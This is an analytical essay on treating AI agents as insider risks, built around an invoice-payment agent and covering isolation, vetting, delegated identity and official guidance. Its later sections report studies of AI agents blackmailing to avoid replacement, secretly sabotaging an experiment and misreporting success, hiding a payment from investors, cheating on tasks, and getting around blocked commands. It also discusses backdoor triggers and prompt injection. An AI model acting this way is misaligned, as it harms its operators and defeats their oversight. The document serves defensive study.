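"Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the harm. A secret is just as exposed when an agent leaks it as when an analyst does, and the official definitions already include unintended harm. But remedies have to address causes, which can differ even when the harm is the same. A background check can help protect a warehouse from an arsonist, but it can't prevent a fire caused by faulty wiring. Pistillo and colleagues' measures for people include engaging an employee who seems to be heading toward a damaging act, but their three recommendations for AI include no equivalent. Their third recommendation is a control that holds whatever the model does, which is what Anderson's panel asked for in 1972.

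Others who call agents insiders also propose remedies that engineers of the software school would accept. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), wants companies to treat frontier models like insider risks in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, because any capable actor with access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He would establish models' identities, limit their privileges, log their activity and create containment boundaries, as companies do when managing people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella would put the controls outside the model, let an authorized person stop it mid-task, and never let a model check its own work. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told SecureWorld that agents need least privilege, access that lasts only as long as the task,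 and behavioral analytics.

Calling AI agents insiders can still be useful. If an agency's rules counted them as insiders, somebody in the agency would have the duty and the budget to watch them. But calling agents insiders is not evidence that vetting, monitoring or an inquiry works on them, so each measure needs to be tested separately.

### How an insider program works

In the CERT guide, Gardner and colleagues describe a working program as one run by a program manager, who preferably reports to the head of the organization or that person's deputy. Programs inside the personnel department tended to concentrate on managing people, while those inside the computer department concentrated on tools and data. A working group drafts procedures, an executive council approves changes, and lawyers review the program's decisions. A small company can manage without dedicated staff if it decides in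 advance who will handle an incident and that person knows what to do.

The program combines records that departments normally keep apart. The personnel department supplies records of performance problems and resignations, and the computer department supplies network logs. Other records come from door-access systems, internal audit, finance, travel, purchasing and confidential reports by colleagues. Only a small core team sees the combined records, because each extra member raises the risk that private information or news of an inquiry will leak. CISA recommended a similar mix of specialists in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*.

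In the guide's example of possible fraud, a manager learns that an employee is in extreme financial difficulty or has suddenly come into unexplained money. The manager tells the security or personnel department, which tells the insider team and the computer incident team. The insider team then monitors financial transactions and personal data that could be sold more closely, and reviews the employee's online activity.

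The inquiry has to stay secret. If the team wants one accountant's login times, it asks for the records of the whole accounting department and one other department. It also runs random audits all year, so that a request for records doesn't alert anyone. Secrecy also protects innocent people. Gardner and colleagues warn that nobody can fully retract an allegation, and that it can ruin a career even after the team clears the suspect.

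Insider-threat programs can also do harm. Employees may stop reporting what they see if they decide that the team running the program is out to catch them. Managers may use the monitoring to judge productivity, or treat a whistleblower as a threat. The executives who pay for the program may lose interest if it raises too many false alarms.

### An insider program for the invoice agent

The company could start by making the manager of accounts payable the invoice agent's named owner and keeping a file that lists the agent's model version, instructions, tools and credentials. The agent also needs its own login. Gardner and colleagues want logs to show who did what, when, where and with what result, but if the agent borrows a clerk's login, its actions will appear under the clerk's name. Gautam says one of the most dangerous practices he sees is users giving agents their own full permissions.

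An agent has no debts or grievances, so the team needs other warning signs. It could look for a new model version, an edit to the instructions, an added permission, a complaint from a supplier, or a change of bank details shortly before a large payment. Debts and grievances still matter for the people who can edit the agent's instructions, since a clerk in financial trouble could now misuse the agent as well as the accounts.

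Suppose a supplier calls to ask why the company has paid a disputed invoice into an old account. The team collects the invoice, the agent's tool requests and the text it produced, then looks for similar payments. Unlike with a clerk, the team can also run a copy of the agent on the same invoice a hundred times, changing one thing at a time. If the wrong payments stop when the team deletes a line of pale grey text from the invoice, an outsider probably hijacked the agent. If they stop only when the team removes the instruction to keep overdue invoices low, the agent was probably pursuing that target in an unintended way. Errors that appear mainly with blurred scans or similar supplier names suggest a mistake. The results vary from run to run, so the team has to compare rates, but these tests provide far better evidence than interviewing a suspect.

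The company can also act on much weaker suspicion, because suspending an agent doesn't ruin a career and mainly leaves invoices unpaid. The team can drop most of the secrecy, but it should keep its messages out of the mailbox the agent reads. Privacy still matters, because the records contain information about suppliers and employees.

Speed is a bigger problem. The manager releases payments on the day the agent drafts them, but detection and response took an average of 15 hours in the Trellix survey that Pogorelec reports. At that speed, the €40,000 would be gone before anyone responded. To prevent this, the monitoring would have to hold suspicious drafts before release, which would make it another payment control, much like the limits in the bank's software.

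An insider program has a clearer advantage with the complaints agent. An employee who knows the business can read a sample of each day's replies and spot a promise the company never meant to make. The first few customers may still receive that promise, but the company can stop the agent before it repeats the promise to hundreds more.

### Vetting and testing before deployment

One case in the CERT guide shows the kind of harm that vetting might have prevented. A bookkeeper wrote more than 70 company checks over about two years to pay her own expenses, and altered the accounting records to show other payees. She took almost $200,000 before a manager noticed irregularities in the check ledger, and the court ordered her to repay only $20,000. She had already been convicted of a similar fraud. Gardner and colleagues note that a background check would have revealed the conviction and probably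 ruled her out for the job.

Such a check works because the applicant is the same person who committed the earlier fraud and a court kept a record of it. The table lists the rough counterparts that Martin and Mercer suggest for an AI system, along with the main weakness of each.

| Check on a clerk | Possible counterpart for a model | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work history and references | The model card, a document about the model's purpose and test results, and its reputation among users | Developers write the cards, and vendors promote their products. |
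| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, kept by a body such as the UK AI Security Institute | AI systems had no such record when Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025. |
| Nationality | Where the developer designed and trained the model | Origin is at best a rough guide to behavior. |
| Criminal associates and large debts | Training data, and values added in later training | The customer usually cannot inspect either. |
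| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty, fairness and "personality" | Results are patchy, and behavior changes with the instructions. |

A model's track record could be more useful than a clerk's in one respect: thousands of companies use the same model, so all of them can learn from a failure at one. But the record belongs to a particular version. When the provider replaces the model, the company has in effect hired someone new under the old name, and Martin and Mercer warn of added risk if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original did.

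Testing makes up for much of what the paper record lacks. A company can watch an agent handle a thousand forged invoices in an afternoon, which no employer could do with a job applicant. Pistillo and colleagues want tests specific to the job, which matters because an agent's conduct depends on its instructions and tools as well as its model. For the invoice agent, the company could set up a copy of the accounting system and a fake bank, then feed the agent false changes of bank details, planted instructions, suppliers with similar names, and disputed invoices that count against an overdue target. The tests should include hostile instructions as well as ordinary ones, because a high score for obedience may be a bad sign. Martin and Mercer report that models trained to follow instructions tend to be easier to manipulate.

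If an agent fails none of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.3 percent. At that rate, a company that receives 200 invoices a day would still have about three failures in a five-day week. The formula also assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones, but an attacker will look for the kind of invoice that nobody thought to test.

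### Agents that misbehave only after deployment

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers and uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent that training, rather than an outside attacker, has left with a wrong goal. Chu compares such an agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals and passes every audit until circumstances change. According to Chu, no test before deployment can detect the agent because "by definition, the agent behaves correctly under evaluation". Detection therefore has to rely on monitoring after deployment.

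The conclusion is true only by definition. Similarly, if a spy is defined as someone who passes vetting, vetting cannot catch spies, but we can't infer from this how many spies in the ordinary sense it catches. A more useful definition would count any agent with a goal its developer or deployer didn't intend, whether or not it passes the tests. Researchers could then measure how many of those agents a test finds.

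Suppose that ten of a hundred candidate models have a goal that would eventually lead them to misdirect payments. A test catches six of the ten and wrongly rejects none of the others. Of the 94 models that pass, four have such a goal, so the risk in choosing one has fallen from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent. Chu's definition picks out those four, so it is no surprise that the test missed them. These numbers are invented, and neither Chu nor Martin and Mercer give a detection rate for models or for people. But a test that catches any bad models has some value, even though no realistic detection rate would make it sufficient.

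The rate will depend on why the agent behaves well during the test. If the test left out the situation that triggers the wrong goal, a broader test may find it. If the agent can tell a test from real work, the company can make the two harder to distinguish. For example, it could slip altered copies of old invoices into the live queue and have the broker discard the resulting drafts, much as an insider team uses random audits to disguise an inquiry.

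Dormant triggers are much harder to find. Someone may have trained the model to behave normally until a particular date or phrase appears, and ordinary tests are very unlikely to include it. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers built such models, and some of the deception survived training meant to remove it. Chu recommends adversarial training and examining the model's internal workings, and accepts that monitoring shows nothing until the trigger fires. Relying on monitoring instead therefore doesn't solve the problem for these agents either. Chu also argues that the triggered behavior would look normal to anyone who didn't know the trigger, but this is too strong for payments, since a supplier will notice a missing €40,000 without knowing about the trigger. A daily payment limit would reduce the loss in the meantime.

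An agent that keeps a memory can drift gradually from its intended behavior as it accumulates experience, so the first test may find nothing wrong. Chu cites simulations in which behavior had changed significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as an order of magnitude at best. Most human insiders who become threats also do so after they are hired, so employers keep checking. A company can do the same by repeating its tests on a copy of the agent that includes its current memory. The invoice agent is unlikely to drift this way if the company deletes its scratch folder after every invoice. It mainly needs a new test whenever somebody changes its model, instructions or tools.

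## The case for combining the two or writing separate rules for agents

A company that writes a sandbox policy for its invoice agent and also tests the agent on a thousand forged invoices is already using both approaches. Some people think combining them is right, and that what remains is to use each for what it does best. Others think both approaches put agents in the wrong category, because an agent is neither a user nor an ordinary program and needs its own rules.

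### Using isolation and oversight together

The best argument for layering the two approaches is that each depends on the other. Monitoring requires accurate records, and an agent that can edit its own logs can hide what it did. Isolation keeps the logs out of the agent's reach. In turn, people monitoring the agent can see when its list of permitted actions no longer fits the business.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States take this view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organizations not to rely on any single security mechanism. For example, they would place agents in enclaves that cannot write to the logs and have several independent monitoring systems compare the agents' own reports with those logs. They also see no need for a separate discipline of AI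 security, since agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. They concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a payment rule misses 10 percent of fraudulent drafts and a human reviewer misses 20 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 2 percent of the fraudulent drafts get past both. But a criminal who copies a real order, supplier and amount will probably fool both, because the rule and the reviewer compare the draft with the same documents. In the worst case, the reviewer misses everything the rule missed, and 10 percent still get through. A phone call to the supplier is a better second layer than another look at the invoice because it brings in new evidence.

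### Agents as a third kind of actor

Most companies' access systems recognize two kinds of account, user accounts for people and service accounts for programs, such as one that makes nightly backups. Administrators often give a service account a long-lived password and leave its permissions unchanged for years, which is tolerable when the program does the same thing every night. An agent chooses its own steps, as a user does, but the company can copy, restart or delete it like any other program.

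Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team on a tight deadline that gives a procurement agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders beyond its delegated authority and renewed contracts at outdated prices. It has also changed suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. Nobody had written down what the agent was for or how much it could decide alone. Bradshaw would give each agent a named sponsor, a bounded mandate with permissions to match, a declared level of autonomy, and records that investigators can follow after an incident.

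The case is hypothetical, but larger bodies have reached similar conclusions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) calls for each agent to have its own identity, lifecycle and accountability. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher and Galluzzo argue that organizations should treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions.

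These proposals are less radical than the phrase "a third kind of actor" suggests. The coalition would extend existing identity systems, and Fisher and Galluzzo think existing methods of delegating access can serve many uses of agents. So far, treating agents as a new category mainly changes what a company records about them.

The stronger case for separate rules comes from questions that neither older field has answered. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines several sources into one answer. A manager might be allowed to see staff rosters, sick-leave totals and office locations separately but not a list showing which employee is ill. Checking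 permissions on each source would not stop the agent from producing that list, and vetting the manager would not settle whether the company should allow it.

### Whose name goes on the payment

The most developed of the separate rules covers delegated identity, where an agent acts for someone else but under its own name. The usual alternative is to let the agent use a person's login.

Suppose a clerk named Ana Silva starts the invoice agent each morning under her own account. When she signs in, the company's login server issues an access token, a string of characters that other systems accept as proof of what she may do. The agent's runtime keeps a copy and attaches it when the model requests a draft payment. The bank's interface checks that the token is valid and that Silva may draft payments, then creates the draft and records her name. The agent can also do anything else her login allows.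 Many such tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies this one also appears in the records as Silva.

With delegated identity, the process has more steps:

1. The company registers the agent in a directory, with its own identifier, a private key and a named owner.
2. Silva authorizes the agent to draft payments for goods received, until 6 p.m. that day.
3. The runtime uses the agent's key to prove the agent's identity to the login server. The server issues a short-lived token that names Silva as the person who delegated the work and the agent as the one doing it, along with the limits she set.
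4. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the login server issues a narrower token that adds the second agent's name. The names form a chain leading back to Silva.
5. The bank's interface checks the agent's identity, the delegation and the limits before it creates the draft, then records all of them.

Much of the technology already exists in OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. Attribit ID, a website on agent identity, describes a proposed extension in which one field of a request names the agent seeking authority, and a field called "act" in the resulting token names the agent that is acting. Fisher and Galluzzo mention two other additions. Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry detailed limits, such as a maximum amount, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a key, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

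After the agent drafts a €40,000 payment and the manager releases it, the two arrangements leave different records.

| Entry in the log | Agent uses Silva's token | Agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the payment | Ana Silva | Invoice agent 1, for Ana Silva |
| Authority for the draft | Silva's role in accounts payable | Delegation 5120: goods received only, expires at 6 p.m. |
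| Other agents involved | None shown | Each agent in the chain, in order |
| Who released the payment | The manager | The manager |

If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the first log makes Silva the obvious suspect. With the second, the company can find every other draft the agent made, withdraw the delegation and leave Silva's account working. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for records of this kind, which separate what a person intended from what an agent carried out.

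Neither log shows whether the supplier's account number was genuine, because the bank received a valid request in both cases. To investigate that, the company would also need a record of which invoice the number came from. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the sources of an agent's data for purposes like this. Although delegated identity alone doesn't prevent the payment, it makes other controls possible. A bank can apply a rule such as "agents may not add payees" only if it can tell the agent from Silva, and a monitoring team needs to make the same distinction when it looks for unusual behavior.

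When an incoming e-mail starts an agent, no one like Silva has requested the work. The agent's owner can give it a standing authorization instead, and the log should name the owner. Naming a clerk who didn't request the work would bring back the original problem.

### What official guidance recommends

As far as the main documents of 2025 and 2026 show, no American or allied agency has yet issued binding controls written specifically for agents in ordinary companies. NIST came closest in August 2025, when it proposed five overlays, which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, adapted to particular kinds of system. Two of them would cover single agents and groups of agents. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace the term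 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Both agent overlays were still proposals then, and the outline NIST had released for discussion dealt with predictive AI.

The paper by Booth and colleagues is also preliminary. NIST published it as a draft on February 5, 2026, and took comments until April 2. It contains questions and possible topics for a demonstration project, but no required controls. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session scheduled for November, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which Booth and colleagues had listed among those for the agent project. These guidelines apply to tokens in general.

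The six-agency guidance is finished and much more specific. CISA (2026) announced its release on May 1. One of its scenarios closely resembles the invoice agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and e-mail and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. The agencies recommend dozens of measures against such failures, but also say that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that edits bank details and drafts €40,000 payments hardly qualifies, so a company that strictly followed this advice would not deploy it in its present form.

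The newest document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The practices address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. The three agencies count an agent hijacked by prompt injection as instructed, so its actions fall outside the definition. If an agent pays a disputed invoice to shorten the overdue list, that could be a control incident, but the same payment by a hijacked agent would not be, so the company needs a plan for both.

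The table sorts the main recommendations into "isolation", which covers limits that software outside the agent enforces in advance, and "oversight", which covers testing, monitoring and responding to the agent's conduct. Human approval has elements of both, since software must hold the action while a person judges it, but the table lists it under oversight.

| Source | Isolation | Insider-style oversight | Neither |
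|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues (topics only) | Authorization policies | Logs that link actions to agents | Agent identification, delegation from named users, tracking of data sources |
| NIST, August post | Narrow, short-lived credentials; sandboxes for agents on users' own machines | Human approval, in moderation | Separate identities for agents |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Least privilege, lists of approved tools, separate enclaves | Behavioral baselines, trust scores, approval of high-impact actions, gradual increases in autonomy | Cryptographic identities, recorded chains of delegation, training against attacks |
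| NIST, NSA and CISA | Network allowlists, single-use infrastructure | Adversarial tests, monitoring, evidence collection, shutdown | Clear task instructions, reports to government and the public |

Every row has entries in all three columns, so the documents support layering. They also support part of the case for separate rules, because identity and delegation fit neither older approach. Some of the oversight measures resemble personnel practices. Gradual increases in autonomy resemble a probation period, and the agencies would lower an agent's trust score after unusual behavior.

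### Which measure has priority

Critics of layering object that "use both" avoids the question. A company has a limited budget, and its agents have work to finish. If a rule delays urgent payments or a monitor needs access to confidential mail, somebody has to decide which measure to relax, and a long list of good practices doesn't help them decide.

The six agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until the field matures. Under this advice, the company should accept a slower agent, but it still has to decide whether a tighter limit or a better monitor should come first. The agencies also recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A fuller rule could add whether the company can describe the forbidden actions exactly enough for software to recognize them.

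Suppose the company already monitors an agent and must decide whether to keep a rule that blocks some of its actions. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful and *L* the loss if it is. Monitoring recovers a share *r* of that loss, and the rule misses a share *m* of the harmful actions. The rule also costs an average of *c* per action in delays, staff time and mistaken refusals. It is worth keeping if

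*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*) > *c*.

If the company can't reverse an action, *r* is close to zero and the rule can prevent more loss. If the company can describe the forbidden actions precisely, *m* is low, and *c* is usually low too because the rule rarely blocks legitimate work.

The following invented figures compare monitoring with a rule for requests to change a supplier's bank details. One request in 500 is fraudulent and would cost €40,000, an average of €80 per request. Monitoring recovers a tenth of the loss, because the money leaves quickly. A rule that requires a confirming phone call misses 5 percent of the frauds and costs €10 in staff time per request. The rule prevents about €68 per request in losses that monitoring would not recover. That is well above the €10 cost, so the rule should stay even if suppliers complain about the delay.

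The result is the opposite for the agent that answers customer complaints. Suppose one reply in 200 contains a bad promise that costs the company €50, an average loss of 25 cents per reply. Monitoring recovers 40 percent of that, leaving a loss of 15 cents. A filter for risky wording stops half the bad promises but also blocks one good reply in ten, at a cost of €5 each time. The filter saves less than 8 cents per reply and costs about 50 cents, so the company should drop it and have employees review replies instead.

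The same reasoning gives an order of priority for four kinds of action.

| | Software can recognize the forbidden actions | Software cannot recognize them reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cannot undo the harm in time** | Block them first, and accept the delay. | Require a person's decision and limit the amount at stake, or don't give the agent the task. |
| **The company can undo the harm in time** | Block them if the rule is cheap. Otherwise let them proceed and flag them. | Let the agent act, and spend the money on review and correction. |

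"In time" means before the harm becomes permanent. A draft payment that can be reversed in the morning may not be reversible by evening. For a team that takes 15 hours, the average in the Trellix survey, a payment that leaves the same day belongs in the top row. A faster team could move it to the bottom row.

Conflicts over access need more care, because reading looks harmless. Suppose the invoice agent asks for another supplier's contract to settle a query. If the agent can also send e-mail to outsiders, reading the contract could lead to an irreversible leak. The company could grant access for that one task and suspend outgoing mail until the task is finished. A monitor that reads every invoice and message is also worth attacking, so it should be able to read and to pause the agent, but not to make payments.

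The top right of the table is the hardest part to manage. Fisher and Galluzzo share Gautam's concern about frequent approval requests and call the problem consent fatigue. A manager who had to spend two minutes on each of 200 invoices a day would need almost seven hours, and would probably stop reading well before the end. If software can clear 95 percent of the invoices, the manager can review the remaining ten in 20 minutes. The agencies suggest that other agents approve actions of moderate importance, and that a person also approve the most serious ones. That saves time, but several agents built on the same model may all accept the same forged invoice.

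The formula also treats *p* as stable, which is reasonable for mistakes but not for attacks. Once a criminal finds wording that works, the chance of fraud can rise from one request in 500 to one in five within a day. For actions that outsiders can trigger, the company should therefore base its limits on the largest loss it could bear rather than the average loss.

Finally, a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one. An employee can correct a supplier's account number in seconds, but if a payment goes out before anyone checks the number, correcting it won't bring the money back. A reviewer therefore shouldn't put that edit in the bottom row just because it is easy to undo. The company should classify each action by the worst outcome it can lead to before the next independent check.

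## Does pursuing goals make an agent more like an insider?

Classifying an action by its worst possible outcome only works if somebody can foresee that outcome. If the broker rejects payments on disputed invoices, an invoice agent with a target for overdue invoices might look for another way to shorten the overdue list. It can still edit supplier records, which include payment terms, so it could change a supplier's terms from 30 days to 90. The disputed invoice would then no longer count as overdue, and the agent would have broken no rule in the policy.

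People who compare agents to insiders think this behavior separates agents from ordinary programs, because designers can't list in advance every route an agent might take. Their opponents answer that limits like Anderson's reference monitor never depended on knowing what untrusted code is trying to do. They think the company's mistake was to let the agent edit payment terms, and that discussing the agent's motives only delays fixing it.

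The two sides often misunderstand each other because "pursuing goals" can mean three things. An agent may search for means, trying other ways to reach a result when one is blocked. It may have lasting goals, which it pursues across separate tasks. Or it may hide what it does. A chess program searches through many moves, but it has no aim beyond the current game and hides nothing. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, did all three.

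### What each approach needs to be true

Isolation doesn't depend on any of these claims, but it has to be far more complete if agents do search. Suppose there are 20 improper ways to shorten the overdue list, and the policy blocks 19 of them but mistakenly leaves the agent able to edit payment terms. A program that stumbles into one of the 20 at random gets through 5 percent of the time. An agent that tries ten different ones gets through half the time, and one that tries all 20 always gets through.

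Vetting depends more on whether an agent's conduct carries over from one task to the next than on whether it pursues goals. An employer keeps a file on a clerk because past conduct helps predict future conduct. Tests before deployment likewise require only that a model's tendencies reappear in similar circumstances. An agent is comparable to a spy only if it keeps an aim while it waits for an opportunity. Chu has this kind of agent in mind when calling the analogy with human insiders "precise".

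A lasting aim has to be stored somewhere. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now keep long-term memory, while most current controls assume short-lived or closely supervised systems. If the company deletes the invoice agent's notes after every invoice, a lasting aim could come only from the model's training or from records the agent rereads.

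A reviewer can easily find violations by reading an agent's notes, but only if the agent reports them there. If the agent hides them, the reviewer needs logs that the agent cannot edit and has to check those logs against something outside the agent's control, such as a supplier's statement.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment, in which language models worked as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, an agent that faced replacement had a compromising e-mail about an executive and could threaten to forward it unless the company kept the agent running. Other scenarios gave the agent a goal that it could reach only by harming the company. Willison reported that Anthropic tested 16 models, and that models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors.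 Anthropic described these as "malicious insider behaviors".

It also said the models did so when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. That condition makes the experiment artificial. A clerk who is about to lose a job can appeal, resign or look for another one, but the researchers had removed the harmless options. They had also made the harmful option obvious, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well an agent searches for options.

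*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause at Anthropic, using three similar tests that tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, from the generation that Anthropic was selling in June 2025, misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average. The paper considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued the story in a typical way. In the sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

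This explanation doesn't fit well with a lasting wish to survive. A spy's loyalty doesn't change with the name on his badge. The finding doesn't make the blackmail less harmful to its victim, but it affects what a company should test, because wording that seems irrelevant can change the result.

Anthropic's attempts to remove the behavior also show that vetting can mislead. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests eventually reduced the measured rate to about 1 percent, but it did not reduce misalignment on other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never committed blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues got better results with a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This training improved behavior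 on the tests even though the conversations looked nothing like them.

Good behavior on the original scenarios is therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than it would have been in 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method for ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios. The models refused to do harm in both when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the new method, many of the blackmail runs hit a length limit before the model finished refusing. The study concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

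### New scenarios in 2026

Lynch, who led the 2025 experiment, built such scenarios with Hughes and colleagues in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one, the agent is a research assistant at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would change how a model reports on itself. The project leader overrules the agent and restricts its right to post messages. The experiment is due to run that night.

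In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," it wrote. It found that the software would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it, and put a file of zeros there. The job ran for three hours and changed nothing in the model. The agent reported success and disclosed the substitution only when the project leader asked whether anyone had made changes missing from the summary.

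This run shows both search and concealment. It is much less clear that it shows a lasting goal, because the researchers wrote the agent's history. They stated in its instructions that it had been on the project for two months, and it learned of its earlier objections by reading old messages. Still, a real agent with access to a company's message archive could take up an old dispute in the same way.

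Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Models interfered openly much more often, stopping or altering the job without permission and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. A company can fairly easily correct an agent that interferes openly, because it knows about the interference.

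These rates are rough, since a model that concealed nothing in 20 runs could still have a true concealment rate of about 15 percent. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by the results because they looked for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted this one against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in particular. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

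Another scenario casts doubt on the idea that a model has one settled goal, or a character that an employer could easily describe. A founder closing his company has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide the payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked, although it refused to falsify board minutes. In another run, the same model told the company's lawyer about the payment and warned the investors after the founder ordered it to stop.

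### How often agents cheat

Blackmail scenarios are so dramatic that they are weak evidence of how an agent that processes invoices will behave. Cheating on ordinary tasks is closer to that agent's work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures this kind of cheating in 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

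| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here means tampering with how the work is scored, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The invoice agent would cheat in a similar way if it changed a supplier's payment terms to shorten the overdue list.

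The differences between models are large enough to matter to a buyer, even though the margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan's scenarios are built to contain an opportunity to cheat, whereas most invoices offer no useful shortcut, so these figures are not the rates at which agents would cheat at work. If one invoice in 100 offered a shortcut and the company received 200 invoices a day, a model that cheats 4.1 percent of the time when it can would cheat about once every 12 working days, and one with a rate of 62.8 percent would cheat more than once a day. The company would have to find out for itself how often the opportunity arises.

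A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although the usual worry is that models do better in them. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A company therefore can't correct a test score by assuming that models always behave worse, or always better, in real use.

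Testers also define and detect cheating differently. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Its automated monitor can miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST similarly describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

### What agents do when told not to

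A model's response to a prohibition reveals more about search than its overall rate of cheating does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33 percent of runs when given no warning, and in 8.5 percent when given a list of forbidden behaviors and threatened with automatic failure. Plain instructions therefore prevented about three-quarters of the cheating. But under the prohibition, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, four cheated more than they had without it, and the cheating shifted from looking up answers online toward probing the systems that ran the test.

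MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a similar shift in work by the developers of the Qwen models. When the developers blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Results like these support the claim that agents search for ways to reach a goal, and people can see this in the logs without judging the agents' motives.

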